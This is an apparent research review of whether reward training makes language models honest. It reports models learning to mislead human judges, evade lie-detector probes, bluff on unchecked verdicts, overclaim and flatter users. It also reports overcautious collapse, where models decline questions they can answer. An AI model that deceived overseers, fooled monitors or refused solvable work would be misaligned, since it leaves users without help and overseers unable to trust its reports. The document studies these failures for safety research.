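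The owners want to ask whether the diamond is still there. They add a part to the model, called the reporter, that answers questions, and train it on situations simple enough that they are sure of the answer. A reporter would pass this training whether it stated the model's beliefs or predicted what the owners would conclude from the video.

| Situation | Camera shows | Reporter that says what the model believes | Reporter that predicts the owners' conclusion |
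|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the thief fails | The diamond | "Still there" | "Still there" |
| Training: the thief gets away with it | An empty stand | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| Training: the thief tapes a crude photo over the lens | An obvious photo | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| Later: the thief feeds the camera a perfect fake | The diamond | "Gone" | "Still there" |

Both reporters earn full reward on every correctly labeled training case. More cases of the same kind don't help tell them apart, because the two agree whenever the owners know the right answer. The owners can find out which one they have only when they ask about something they don't know, and perhaps not even then. If the owners mislabel a training case, the reporter that predicts their conclusions earns more reward, because it reproduces the mistake.

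The same ambiguity affects a model that answers questions about the Tay Bridge. It could learn to say what it believes, or to say what a person with a search engine would accept. Both habits produce the same date for the collapse but could produce different answers about the driver.

### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues turned the objection into a theorem in June 2026. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with a node for each fact about the world, each decision by the agent and each reward. Arrows run from causes to effects, except that an arrow into a decision means the agent knows the value of the node it comes from when it decides.

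In their example, an agent reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, then answers a question about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the diagram has arrows from sunshine to each of them. The developers have no instrument that records sunshine, so their reward can't depend on it directly and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. The agent may still be able to infer from the measurements whether the sun was out. It counts as honest if it gives the answer it considers most likely.

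The argument has five steps:

1. An evaluator rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess about the truth.
2. During training, the evaluator's best guess is always right.
3. An agent that aims to give the true answer and an agent that aims to give the evaluator's answer therefore earn the same reward in every training situation.
4. In some situation outside training, the evaluator would be wrong, and there the two agents answer differently.
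5. A training method that has no preference between agents that do equally well in training may produce either of them.

No such method can guarantee an honest agent, however good the feedback is. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so the theorem holds even if the agent has no strange concepts that are hard to put into human language.

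Imperfect feedback makes things worse if the agent can predict the mistakes. Suppose an engineer labels programs as correct or faulty but always overlooks one kind of bug, which occurs in 2% of the programs. An agent that correctly reports every bug will match 98% of the labels, while an agent that predicts the engineer's labels will match all of them. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every agent that earns the highest possible reward in such a case simulates the evaluator. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect, because the agent can't predict them.

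### How much the theorem leaves open

The fifth step is that training may produce either agent. This step doesn't specify how likely each outcome is, so the theorem would hold whether a method produced an honest agent 999 times in 1,000 or once in 1,000.

A similar argument applies to almost anything a model learns from examples. Friedl and colleagues derive the theorem from a more general result about any two goals that require the same behavior in training and different behavior elsewhere. A model that has learned to add from examples could follow some other rule for numbers it has never seen, but that possibility alone is a weak reason to expect that it will.

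Christiano and colleagues deliberately set a strict standard, rejecting a training strategy if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, regardless of how likely that case is. They also find it plausible at first sight that training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter, since the model already has to understand the situation and may only need to put that understanding into words.

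The disagreement is therefore largely about which reporter is easier to learn. The honest one seems easier, because predicting the owners' conclusion requires an account of how they reason as well as the model's own view of the vault. But a language model learns from so much human writing that it may already be very good at predicting what people would believe. Its own knowledge of the vault might be much harder to put into words. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to make the honest reporter easier to learn and concluded that none was sufficient.

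Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to use a model's tendency to predict its evaluator. Such a model would have to tell the truth if it believed its evaluator was infallible. They trained a model to judge a user's answers to one-digit sums and told it each time how easily the evaluator could be swayed. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the evaluator. They then told the trained model that its evaluator could not be swayed at all, a description it had never seen in training.

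Models without these descriptions accepted 48% of wrong answers, and models with them accepted 22%. The 22% is an average over nine runs that differed only in random seed. Six runs learned to act on the description, while three remained about as sycophantic as the original model. So the same training generalized well or badly depending on chance, which is consistent with the theorem, and the experiment gives a rough idea of the odds. However, the experiment used one-digit sums, and honesty already earned more in training whenever the evaluator offered less than 1 point for accepting a wrong answer.

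The theorem also applies only to training that scores behavior. If the overseer could read a model's beliefs from its internal activations, those beliefs would no longer be hidden. Friedl and colleagues suggest such feedback as future work. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models that answered truthfully when the prompt contained the name Alice and could answer falsely when it contained the name Bob. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads activations, was trained on easy questions in Alice's prompts and then recovered much of the truth about hard questions in Bob's prompts. Rewarding a model based on a probe's output, as in training with lie detectors, could teach the model to fool the probe.

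The experiments on self-reports give some evidence about the likelihoods that the theorem leaves out. GPT-4.1's hidden objectives were hard to spot from its conversations, so a model that predicted what an outside reader would conclude should have kept denying them, but the fine-tuned model admitted them. Likewise, Dietz and colleagues' reviewer caught twice as many of the exploiting responses as an ordinary Llama given only the text.

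But both models could have learned to predict an overseer who knows more than an outside reader. Whoever labeled the high-school questions knew the answers. The reviews used to train Dietz and colleagues' extra weights came from a model that was also shown how the same task turned out under different instructions. A model that learned to say what such an overseer would say would also disclose an objective written in its prompt. To distinguish this from honesty, an experimenter needs questions on which the model's beliefs differ from what even the best-informed overseer in training would have concluded, and needs to know the answers to score the test.

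## Do models learn which claims the overseer can check?

The theorem on latent knowledge does not show how often training produces a model that says what its overseer will accept. Such a model would be careful only with claims the overseer can check. It has a strong incentive to learn which claims those are when unchecked claims earn a bonus. With the made-up rewards used earlier, a model that is 50% sure of a claim loses 1 point on average by making it if the overseer always checks claims of that kind, and gains 0.5 if the overseer never does. If the model can tell the two kinds apart, it does best to guess only on claims the overseer never checks.

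An overseer that can't check answers has to give sound and invented ones the same reward, as in Mason and Anand's example. But the reward can differ between checked and unchecked claims, and a model can learn that difference by trial and error.

A model's behavior, its internal representations or its answers when asked could each provide evidence that it has learned which claims its overseer can check. Suppose that after training, a model gives dates only when it is sure of them but confidently describes what Victorian train drivers felt. This behavior matches what an overseer with a search engine can check, but the model may just have learned one habit for dates and another for feelings. A model with an internal estimate of what its overseer can check could also adapt to a new overseer. For example, it might become more careful with claims about Dundee's newspapers if the new overseer had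 an index of every article and its length.

A model could act on the limits of what an overseer can check without being able to state them, just as people speak grammatically without being able to explain the rules. It could also know that archives take days to search without using that knowledge when it decides what to claim.

### Training against an overseer that misses things

Most of the evidence concerns behavior. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks and then had people judge the results. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs and earned its reward by passing the two simplest of about 34 tests. The researchers chose this reward because people who checked such programs usually tried only two or three simple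 tests.

Training the models made human judges 6 to 14 percentage points more likely to approve their answers, depending on the set-up, but the answers were barely more accurate. The judges' rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programs. They had 3 minutes for each reading question and 10 for each program.

Later work cast doubt on the reading result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that the network scoring the arguments never saw the story. The model saw only the start of it, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the scoring network could only reward arguments that sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues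 gave the full story to both the model and the scoring network, and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limited information was a deliberate part of a realistic design. The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human judging. The critics accept that training on human approval can reward models for misleading people.

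The correction let the scoring network check answers, but it also gave the story to the model, which could explain much of the gain by itself. Comparing the original and corrected versions therefore doesn't isolate the effect of an overseer that can check. In the original version, the scoring network couldn't check any of the answers, so there was no boundary between checkable and uncheckable claims for the model to learn.

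The programming task did have a boundary, because a program could earn the full reward while failing every test but the two simplest. Its results are therefore better evidence that the limits of the checks shaped the model's behavior. However, the set-up cut off about a third of the programming prompts, and Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the model on the full prompts. Bottman and Oblomkov's program-checking models also faced a clear boundary, and some learned to bluff by giving the verdict that was rewarded without being checked.

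### Varying how much the overseer catches

A better test changes what the overseer can catch and keeps everything else the same. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) did this with 65,000 pairs of answers, one truthful and one deceptive, where the deceptive answer contradicts information in the prompt. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened with the app's recommendations. The prompt includes a log of the app recommending unsuitable content to children. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the deceptive one says nothing unusual happened.

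In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the overseer preferred a lie to the truth unless a lie detector, a probe on a model's activations, flagged the lie. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, the truth earned 1 and a detected lie earned −1. They varied the share of lies the detector caught and trained models either with GRPO, on the models' own answers, or with direct preference optimization (DPO), on a fixed set of answer pairs.

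| Algorithm | Lies the detector caught | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Three factors favored honesty:

- **Detector accuracy.** With GRPO, deception rose above 85% once the detector caught fewer than about three quarters of the lies.
- **Less exploration.** With DPO, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.
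- **A stronger pull toward the original model.** Training usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a larger penalty brought deception close to zero. When it caught about 90%, the size of the penalty mattered much less.

Judging by the rewards, the deceptive models seem to have adapted to this particular detector. If the detector catches a share *d* of lies, a lie earns 2(1 − *d*) − *d* = 2 − 3*d* on average, which is more than the 1 point for the truth only if *d* is below a third. At 57%, a lie earns 0.29 on average, yet the model trained against that detector lied almost all the time. Lying could earn more than telling the truth only if the detector caught the model's own lies much less often than the lies in the data, and Cundy and Gleave report that the trained models did evade it with very high probability.

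This is the clearest evidence that an overseer's limits can shape a model's behavior. It doesn't show that the models represented those limits internally, since a model can find rewarded answers by trial and error without any such representation. The lies were also checkable in the ordinary sense, because anyone who read the prompt could have spotted them. The models were small (1 to 8 billion parameters).

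Two experiments described earlier are also relevant here. Kenton and colleagues' unaided judge became less reliable during training, and their critic turned to bluffing when its judge was weaker. Most of Harris and colleagues' models adapted to the description of a new evaluator, so they must have used some information about it. However, the descriptions stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed, so the models didn't have to work out for themselves what the evaluator could check.

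### What released models do

If commercial training has taught models which claims users and graders can check, the models' errors should cluster among the claims that users and graders can't check. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often models claim too much. In August 2026, the researchers ran nine models on 178 requests that users had sent to K-Dense Web, their company's commercial assistant for scientific work. Three language models opened any files the tested model had left, then graded each result without knowing which model had produced it.

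The graders marked 31.4% of assessments for overclaiming, more than for any other fault. Each model received 534 assessments, and the rate ranged from 6.4% for one model to 68.2% for another. This wide range suggests that overclaiming depends heavily on how developers build and train their models.

A single overclaiming rate can't show whether a model overclaims mainly where nobody can check. That would require comparing claims such as "I saved the chart", which a user can check by opening a folder, with claims the user can't check, such as "this gene drives the disease". The requests also had no reference answers, so the graders could mark only the overclaiming they recognized. The rates could therefore miss many of the overclaims that are hard to check.

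A comparison across several years looks more like a natural experiment. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) tested whether 50 widely cited findings still held for 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. In 2023, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake. Recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely invented a reference when Queen and Zou gave them the same prompts. Over the same period, models' tendency to praise whatever the user says they prefer grew stronger.

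Checkability could explain the difference. Trainers can easily penalize invented references because a program can look them up. Undeserved praise is harder to penalize because no program can show that it is undeserved, and users tend to like it. But Queen and Zou compared finished models whose training differed in many ways, so the difference may have other causes. For example, newer models may invent fewer references partly because they have memorized more real ones.

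Their other results only partly fit the explanation. In its favor, newer models have largely stopped abandoning correct answers when a user challenges them, and an answer key can catch that form of flattery. But models still invent software packages, though less than before, and an invented package is as easy to look up as an invented reference. Models' random numbers have become less evenly distributed, although a program could measure that in seconds. A preference for AI-written abstracts has faded, even though it is partly a matter of taste.

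It is also uncertain how much sycophancy has grown. Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception had largely disappeared. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that every model tested was sycophantic, but that the upward trend since 2024 was small and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.136).

New models invent fewer references when tested, but invented references are becoming more common in published papers. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references and found a sharp rise in nonexistent ones, conservatively estimating 146,932 in 2025 alone. The number in print also depends on how many people write with AI and which models they use, so it can rise while the newest models improve.

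Yang and colleagues' experiment on user pressure gives another reason not to treat all uncheckable claims alike. They also tested how often eight models, with extended reasoning switched off, gave in on questions other than the logic puzzles described earlier.

| What the user pressed the model to accept | How often it gave in |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a factual question | 1.3% |
| An exact figure for something unmeasured or nonexistent | 8.0% |
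| One side of a contested policy question | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

Nobody can look up the right answer on either invented figures or personal choices, yet the models gave in almost ten times as often on personal choices. Yang and colleagues attribute this to training that discourages inventing figures and taking political sides but sets no rule about personal choices. If so, how trainers reward claims that nobody can check matters at least as much as the lack of a check.

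Their puzzle results also show how easy it is to confuse what the model can check with what the overseer can check. On the puzzles that took many clues to refute, the models gave in 35.5% of the time when they couldn't solve the puzzle and 3.5% when they could. An overseer with a puzzle-solving program could have checked all of those answers. Separating the two limits requires claims that the model can check and the overseer can't.

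### Looking for the limits inside the model

If a probe could predict from a model's activations which claims its overseer can check, that could show that the model represents the overseer's limits. The probe would have to work on claims to which the model assigns equal confidence, since otherwise it might only be detecting confidence. No such probe appears to have been published, and existing probes in this area test for truth or deception.

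Wen and colleagues tested a deception probe on models trained for human approval, and it did no better than guessing. The same method had almost perfectly detected a model deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, scoring 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing. The probe may have measured the wrong signal, but a model can also write a misleading answer without representing it internally as wrong, in which case there is no deliberate deception to detect.

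Better lie detectors may not soon settle whether models learn which claims an overseer can check. Cooney and colleagues tested four kinds of detector on 13 models they had built, using the models' written reasoning to verify that they believed the opposite of what they said. They also tested the detectors on 31 other models that had been told to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. But they concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. A detector that identifies when a model believes an overseer can't check something would need a similar test, using models known to hold that belief.

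### Asking models what a check can settle

No published study appears to have asked a model whether a particular judge could verify its claims and then had the judge try. The closest test is in *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026), which asked four models whether a fixed procedure could determine if someone had met a requirement, or if that took judgment. For example, a few lines of code can confirm that a company has kept its logs for 24 months, but deciding if a disclosure is "adequate" takes judgment.

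The models classified 832 requirements, including some from the EU's AI Act, guidance from the US financial regulator FINRA and the rules for an AI agent that handles credit. On clear cases, their agreement scored between 0.92 and 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On the AI Act and FINRA texts, agreement fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o classified 41 of the 231 requirements in those texts as checkable by a fixed procedure, while Llama 3.1 classified 145.

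The direction of the models' errors also depended on the material. GPT-4o wrongly labeled some requirements that called for judgment as ones a fixed procedure could settle. It made this mistake on only 1% of such requirements in the regulatory texts, but on 71% in the credit agent's rules. A newer reasoning model made it more often, on 41% in the regulatory texts and 92% in the credit agent's rules.

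One of those rules forbids the agent to record a customer's consent unless the customer has explicitly given it. The record has a field for consent, but the agent fills it in, so reading it with code shows only what the agent wrote. It would be a mistake to think the rule is easy to check because the field exists. A model that made the same mistake about its own claims would call a claim checkable whenever the overseer had something to look up, even something the model had written itself.

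Ambiguity might explain some of the disagreement between models, but individual models also contradicted themselves. When Rhodes reworded borderline requirements without changing their meaning, GPT-4o changed its classification 44% of the time, compared with 7% for clear cases. Claude Opus did so 33% of the time, compared with 5% for clear cases.

More detailed instructions with worked examples made the models agree more often about the regulatory texts, but the answers they newly agreed on were often wrong. On the 71 requirements where the instructions turned disagreement into a unanimous answer, that answer was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for always answering "checkable".

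A language model helped assign the reference labels used to calculate these accuracy figures, but the agreement scores don't depend on those labels. The models again agreed poorly on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted without seeing their answers, with scores between 0.34 and 0.48. The credit agent's rules included only 24 requirements that called for judgment, so the percentages for those requirements are rough.

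Rhodes's results suggest that models, when asked, can say which claims are checkable only in clear cases. The results don't show how well a model could label its own claims for a given overseer. A fixed procedure can check less than a person can, since an experienced lawyer might well be able to establish whether a disclosure is adequate. The models also hadn't been trained against the checks in question, so they couldn't have learned from experience what those checks would miss.

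## Does the penalty make models hedge everywhere?

A model that can't tell which of its claims an overseer can check might be equally cautious about all of them. Evans and colleagues warned of this, saying that every statement might come with a caveat. In the extreme, training can produce a model that says "I don't know" to questions it can solve. A small change in the rewards can instead produce a model that bluffs on almost everything. In November 2026, Bottman and Oblomkov set out to predict, before training starts, which kind of model a run will produce.

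### When the certain reward wins

In the program-checking task, the verdict "correct" earns a fixed reward *b* without any check, so *b* is a positive *u*. The verdict "buggy" earns *r* only if the model supplies an input on which the program fails. On a buggy program, the model finds such an input with probability *p*. It can bluff by answering "correct" and earn *b* for certain, or make an honest attempt and earn *pr* on average.

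Suppose *b* is 0.3, *r* is 0.4 and *p* is 0.7, and the model judges one buggy program eight times. Three answers are bluffs, which earn 0.3 each, and five are attempts, which earn 0.28 on average. The group's average is 0.2875, so training makes bluffs more likely, because a bluff is 0.0125 above that average and the average attempt is 0.0075 below it. If *r* is 0.6 instead, attempts earn 0.42 on average, which is 0.045 above the new group average of 0.375, so training makes attempts more likely.

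A different split between bluffs and attempts would change the size of these gaps but not their direction. Attempts gain on bluffs whenever

*pr*/*b* > 1

Bottman and Oblomkov's baseline prediction is that honesty survives above this threshold and collapses below it. This is Chow's rule with the roles reversed, because here the honest option is the risky one. A collapse is also hard to undo, because once all eight answers in a group are bluffs, they all earn the same reward and training can't reinforce any of them over the others.

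### Why the threshold moves during training

The baseline treats *p* as fixed, but a model rewarded only for inputs that work gets better at finding them, which raises *p*. A run that starts just below the threshold can recover if *p* rises far enough before the model stops making attempts, a situation Bottman and Oblomkov call a race.

The researchers studied this on a logic task in which the model reads some facts and rules and judges whether a particular conclusion follows. A proof shows that it follows, and a full list of everything that does follow shows that it doesn't if the conclusion is missing from the list. To imitate the program task, the researchers rewarded the verdict "it follows" even without a proof, so the model could bluff by giving that verdict.

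For comparison, they trained other copies of the model with a lottery instead of a real check. The honest verdict earned *r* with a fixed probability, equal to the model's starting *p*, whether or not its list was right. The average reward was the same at the start, but the model gained nothing by improving its lists. They ran nine matched pairs below the threshold. All nine lottery runs collapsed. Of the nine runs with a real check, five ended mostly honest, two collapsed and two ended in between.

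At a ratio of 0.95, the share of honest verdicts in the four checked runs fell to lows of between 6% and 48%, then finished at 68% to 85%. By then the success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio to about 1.07. Very little of the increase in success rate came from avoiding harder problems. Well above the threshold, verdicts in the lottery runs stayed honest too, so the check affects the outcome mainly when the rewards are close.

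The second correction concerns programs that really are correct. On these, "correct" is the right verdict and earns *b*, while "buggy" earns nothing. Training therefore pushes the model towards "correct", and because the same weights produce both verdicts, the push carries over to buggy programs. With this included, a training step makes the model more honest only if

*p̃r*/*b* > 1 + *κ*

Here *p̃* is the success rate averaged over buggy programs, with more weight on those that still get both verdicts. The term *κ* is the pull from the correct programs relative to the pull from the buggy ones, scaled by how far an update on one kind moves the verdict on the other. Bottman and Oblomkov measured that scaling from the models' gradients before training. For the two code models they tested, the ratio *pr*/*b* had to be about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the start.

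The pull toward calling programs correct weakens once the model calls nearly all correct programs correct, because a group of identical verdicts provides no training signal. At a ratio between 1 and 2.1, the share of buggy programs the model flags should therefore fall and then rise. At a ratio of 1.25, a 3-billion-parameter coding model went from flagging 66% of buggy programs to flagging none, then recovered to 39% by the end of training.

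When the researchers left correct programs out of training, the early fall disappeared. After ten steps, the model flagged 92% of buggy programs, compared with 26% in the ordinary run. But by step 30, it also called every correct program buggy.

### Seven tests of the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the baseline in seven conditions. They counted a run as collapsed if, at its last test, the model gave the honest verdict on at most 20% of the relevant items, and as surviving if it did so on at least 60%. "Extra training" means an earlier round that rewarded only valid certificates, which raised *p*. In the last row, the honest response is to answer the question, and "I don't know" earns the certain reward.

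| Condition | Starting *p* | Ratio at which every run collapsed | Ratio at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.77 | none found | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
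| School mathematics with "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above a ratio of 1 ended in collapse. At the ratios in the "collapsed" column, the models gave at most 3% honest verdicts by the end.

The same reward can also have opposite effects on two versions of a model. With *r* at 1.39 times *b*, none of three runs survived on the three-level logic task, but all three did after extra training. A trainer can't tell from the reward alone whether the model will learn to bluff, so they have to measure how often its certificates succeed.

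The extra training supports using certificates. It gave no reward for unsupported verdicts, and the models gave honest verdicts 90% to 99.5% of the time throughout. This reward rule works for the logic task because both verdicts have a certificate, whereas in the program task "correct" has none.

The evidence for the exact threshold is weak. Most of the ratios in the table come from only one or two runs, and every code run used a single random seed. The gap between 0.95 and 2.00 on code is also wide. The models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, trained for at most 200 steps, and did narrow tasks with short answers.

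The researchers also left out standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They calculate that including it would lower the threshold to about 0.77 on the two-level logic task, but they didn't train with it. A developer who uses the standard algorithm should expect a similar pattern with a different threshold.

### What a collapsed model still represents

Before the reinforcement learning began, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to the logic model's activations to tell conclusions that follow from those that don't. They then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models, which were declaring almost everything provable. Given one conclusion of each kind, the probe ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time, so the models' activations still separated the two. Bottman and Oblomkov use this result to justify calling the behavior "bluffing".

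However, the scores for invalid conclusions had moved towards those for valid ones. With its original cut-off, the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of the invalid conclusions, so an overseer relying on that cut-off would have missed most of the bluffs. The model's internal verdict may have partly changed along with its output, even though the information needed for the right answer remained.

### Paying too much for bug reports

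The training pressure that makes the model flag buggy programs also pushes it to flag correct ones, so raising the ratio *r* to protect honesty could cause false alarms. From the same gradient measurements, Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that false alarms would start to spread at a ratio of about 2.2. They then trained both code models at ratios of 2 and 3.

| Model | Ratio | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct | Average of the two |
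|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | before training | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| | 2 | 74% | 79% | 76.5% |
| | 3 | 93% | 45% | 69% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | before training | 65% | 74% | 69.5% |
| | 2 | 66% | 78% | 72% |
| | 3 | 87% | 52% | 69.5% |

At a ratio of 3, both models call about half of the correct programs buggy. On an even mix of buggy and correct programs, the coding model does worse than before training, and Phi does no better. Both models became more likely to call any program buggy, so a test on buggy programs alone would have shown an improvement.

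On code, the range of penalties that avoids both problems is also very narrow. Honesty rises from the start only when the penalty is above about 2.1, and false alarms begin to spread at about 2.2.

The trainer can avoid a permanently high reward by setting it high at first and cutting it later. In the first phase, the checked reward is high enough to keep the model attempting, so *p* rises. The trainer then measures *p* again and lowers *r*, keeping the new ratio above 1.

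Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on the three-level logic task, using the extra training as the generous phase, which raised *p* from 0.66 to 0.77. They then cut the reward to a level at which the original model's ratio would have been 0.92 and the improved model's was 1.07. In three runs, the improved model's share of honest verdicts never fell below 67% and ended at 78% to 82%. When they trained the original model at that reward from the start, its share fell to between 4% and 15% and ended at 20% to 47%.

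The first phase needs the check as well as the generous reward. On the two-level task, a model whose first phase used the lottery kept its honest verdicts but did not improve. After the reward was cut, its rate of honest verdicts fell to 29% before recovering to 83%. The researchers haven't tried the schedule on code, where a generous first phase could itself make false alarms more common.

### When "I don't know" is the certain reward

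The same comparison covers the error penalties described earlier, where a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −*L*. Adding *L* to all three changes none of the differences within a group, so training proceeds as before. A right answer now earns 1 + *L*, "I don't know" earns *L* for certain, and a wrong answer earns 0. With *r* = 1 + *L* and *b* = *L*, the threshold *pr*/*b* = 1 becomes

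*L* = *p*/(1 − *p*)

Bottman and Oblomkov used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the GSM8K school mathematics problems. When the model answered, it was right 70.1% of the time, which gives a break-even penalty of 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. They trained it for 100 steps at four penalties.

| Penalty | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Problems declined after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
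| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

The collapse therefore begins at a penalty somewhere between 2.9 and 9.4, above the break-even point. At 2.9, the model kept answering because its accuracy rose past the required 75% within 40 steps. At 9.4, its accuracy reached 77% in one run and 80% in the other, well short of the required 90%, and it stopped answering.

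At a penalty of 9.4, the model also declined every problem it had solved eight times out of eight before training. An ideal decision-maker would have kept answering those. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* explains how training can miss the option of answering selectively. Suppose the penalty is 9, and a model has 99% confidence in half its answers and 50% in the rest. Answering everything earns −1.55 per question on average, declining everything earns 0, and answering only the high-confidence half earns 0.45.

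If the model's caution is partly a general tendency that applies to all questions, the heavy losses on the uncertain half push it towards declining everything. The average reward rises from −1.55 towards 0 as the model declines more questions, so training appears to improve steadily even as the model stops answering.

Training usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which can pull the model back towards answering. The paper proves that this pull weakens along with the reward signal as answers become rare. Within ten training steps in its experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. The proofs cover simplified models, and an ordinary language model doesn't meet all of the proofs' conditions.

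The same paper finds that standard GRPO can erase the effect of the penalty's size. If seven of a group's eight responses decline and one answers wrongly, dividing by the standard deviation gives the wrong answer a score of about −2.6, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. A right answer in its place would have scored about +2.6. When answers are this rare, training favours answering whenever the model is more than 50% sure, even if the trainer wanted it to answer only above 90%.

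Some models go through a period of declining almost everything and then recover. With a penalty of 10, Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model declined 97% of the easier puzzles at about step 80. By step 300 it declined only 10% of them, but still over 95% of the harder ones. A trainer who stopped at step 80 would have concluded that the penalty made the model useless. Bottman and Oblomkov's race could explain the recovery, since the model was still answering a few easy puzzles and could improve on them.

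### Training that avoids the collapse

A strong incentive for caution can make a model abstain every time, but other results are possible. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded success with 1, error with 0 and a safe fallback, such as "I don't know", with an amount *c* in between. They first trained a small network to cross a maze, with an easily reached safe square as the fallback. With *c* at 0.4, the network soon learned under two standard algorithms to go straight to the safe square every time. With one of these algorithms, they also varied *c* and found the same behavior at every value they tried from 0.3 upwards. That algorithm worked better when *c* was below the network's current success rate, as Bottman and Oblomkov's baseline implies, since the ratio here is *p*/*c*.

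The fix was to change what training maximizes. The new objective is

(1 − *c*) log(chance of success) + *c* log(chance of avoiding an error)

Because of the logarithm, doubling the chance of success from 1% to 2% counts as much as doubling it from 50% to 100%. So a model that almost always falls back still has a strong incentive to try.

A high abstention rate alone does not show that a model is too cautious. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, training with *c* at 0.8 cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. The trained model must have declined nearly three quarters of the problems, but the original model could solve only about a fifth of them, and most of the new abstentions replaced errors.

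Arora and colleagues trained one language model at five levels of caution, described in the prompt with phrases such as "avoid guessing". Mohamadi and colleagues' single model adapted only weakly to a penalty stated in the prompt. Given Arora and colleagues' work, the cause may have been the training method rather than a limit on what one model can learn.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* proposes a different fix. During training, the model answers every question and reports its confidence, so it can't learn to stop answering. Training rewards both accuracy and calibration, and the threshold is applied only afterward. The paper reports that this improved accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered.

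In two comparisons, training on abstention directly worked better than training models to report confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues' cautious model outperformed a confidence-reporting one at high penalties, and Arora and colleagues' method gave more right answers and fewer errors than another confidence-reporting method. Confidence reporting may still be the safer choice for a trainer who can't watch for collapse, though it performs somewhat worse.

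### Whether caution spreads to questions the model can answer

A model that declines one in five of the questions it could have answered is harder to spot than one that declines them all. Researchers have measured this partial loss since at least 2023. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) compares a model's responses before and after training. Its over-conservativeness score is the share of questions the model used to get right that it now declines. Its prudence score is the share the model now declines among questions it got wrong or declined before and still doesn't get right.

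In one study, researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions it had shown it could answer correctly and to say "I don't know" to the rest. On questions like those in training, the four versions of their method declined between 10% and 16% of the questions the model could answer. On a different set of questions, they declined between 10% and 24%. The version that declined 24% also declined 65% of the questions it couldn't answer, the highest share of the four.

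The caution spread, but it remained selective. The trained models declined 34% to 87% of questions about research too recent for them to know, compared with 4% to 9% of questions whose answers they almost certainly knew. The over-conservativeness score may also overstate how often the models declined questions they could answer, because it counts a lucky guess before training as knowledge.

A newer test is less encouraging. *DeclineCraft* (2026) examined two models fine-tuned to abstain with a method called Trust-Align. The smaller model's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%, and the larger model's fell from 57.9% to 24.5%. On the questions they still attempted, both were about as accurate as the models they started from (52.2% against 50.3% for the smaller, and 57.4% against 60.5% for the larger).

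The models don't seem to have declined mainly the questions they would have got wrong, because that should have made their remaining answers much more accurate than they were. On the 395 answerable questions that the smaller model declined, the original model had been right 43.2% of the time, only a little below its overall rate. *DeclineCraft* tests how well the training carries over to a new setting, so these models may be more selective on the tasks they were trained for.

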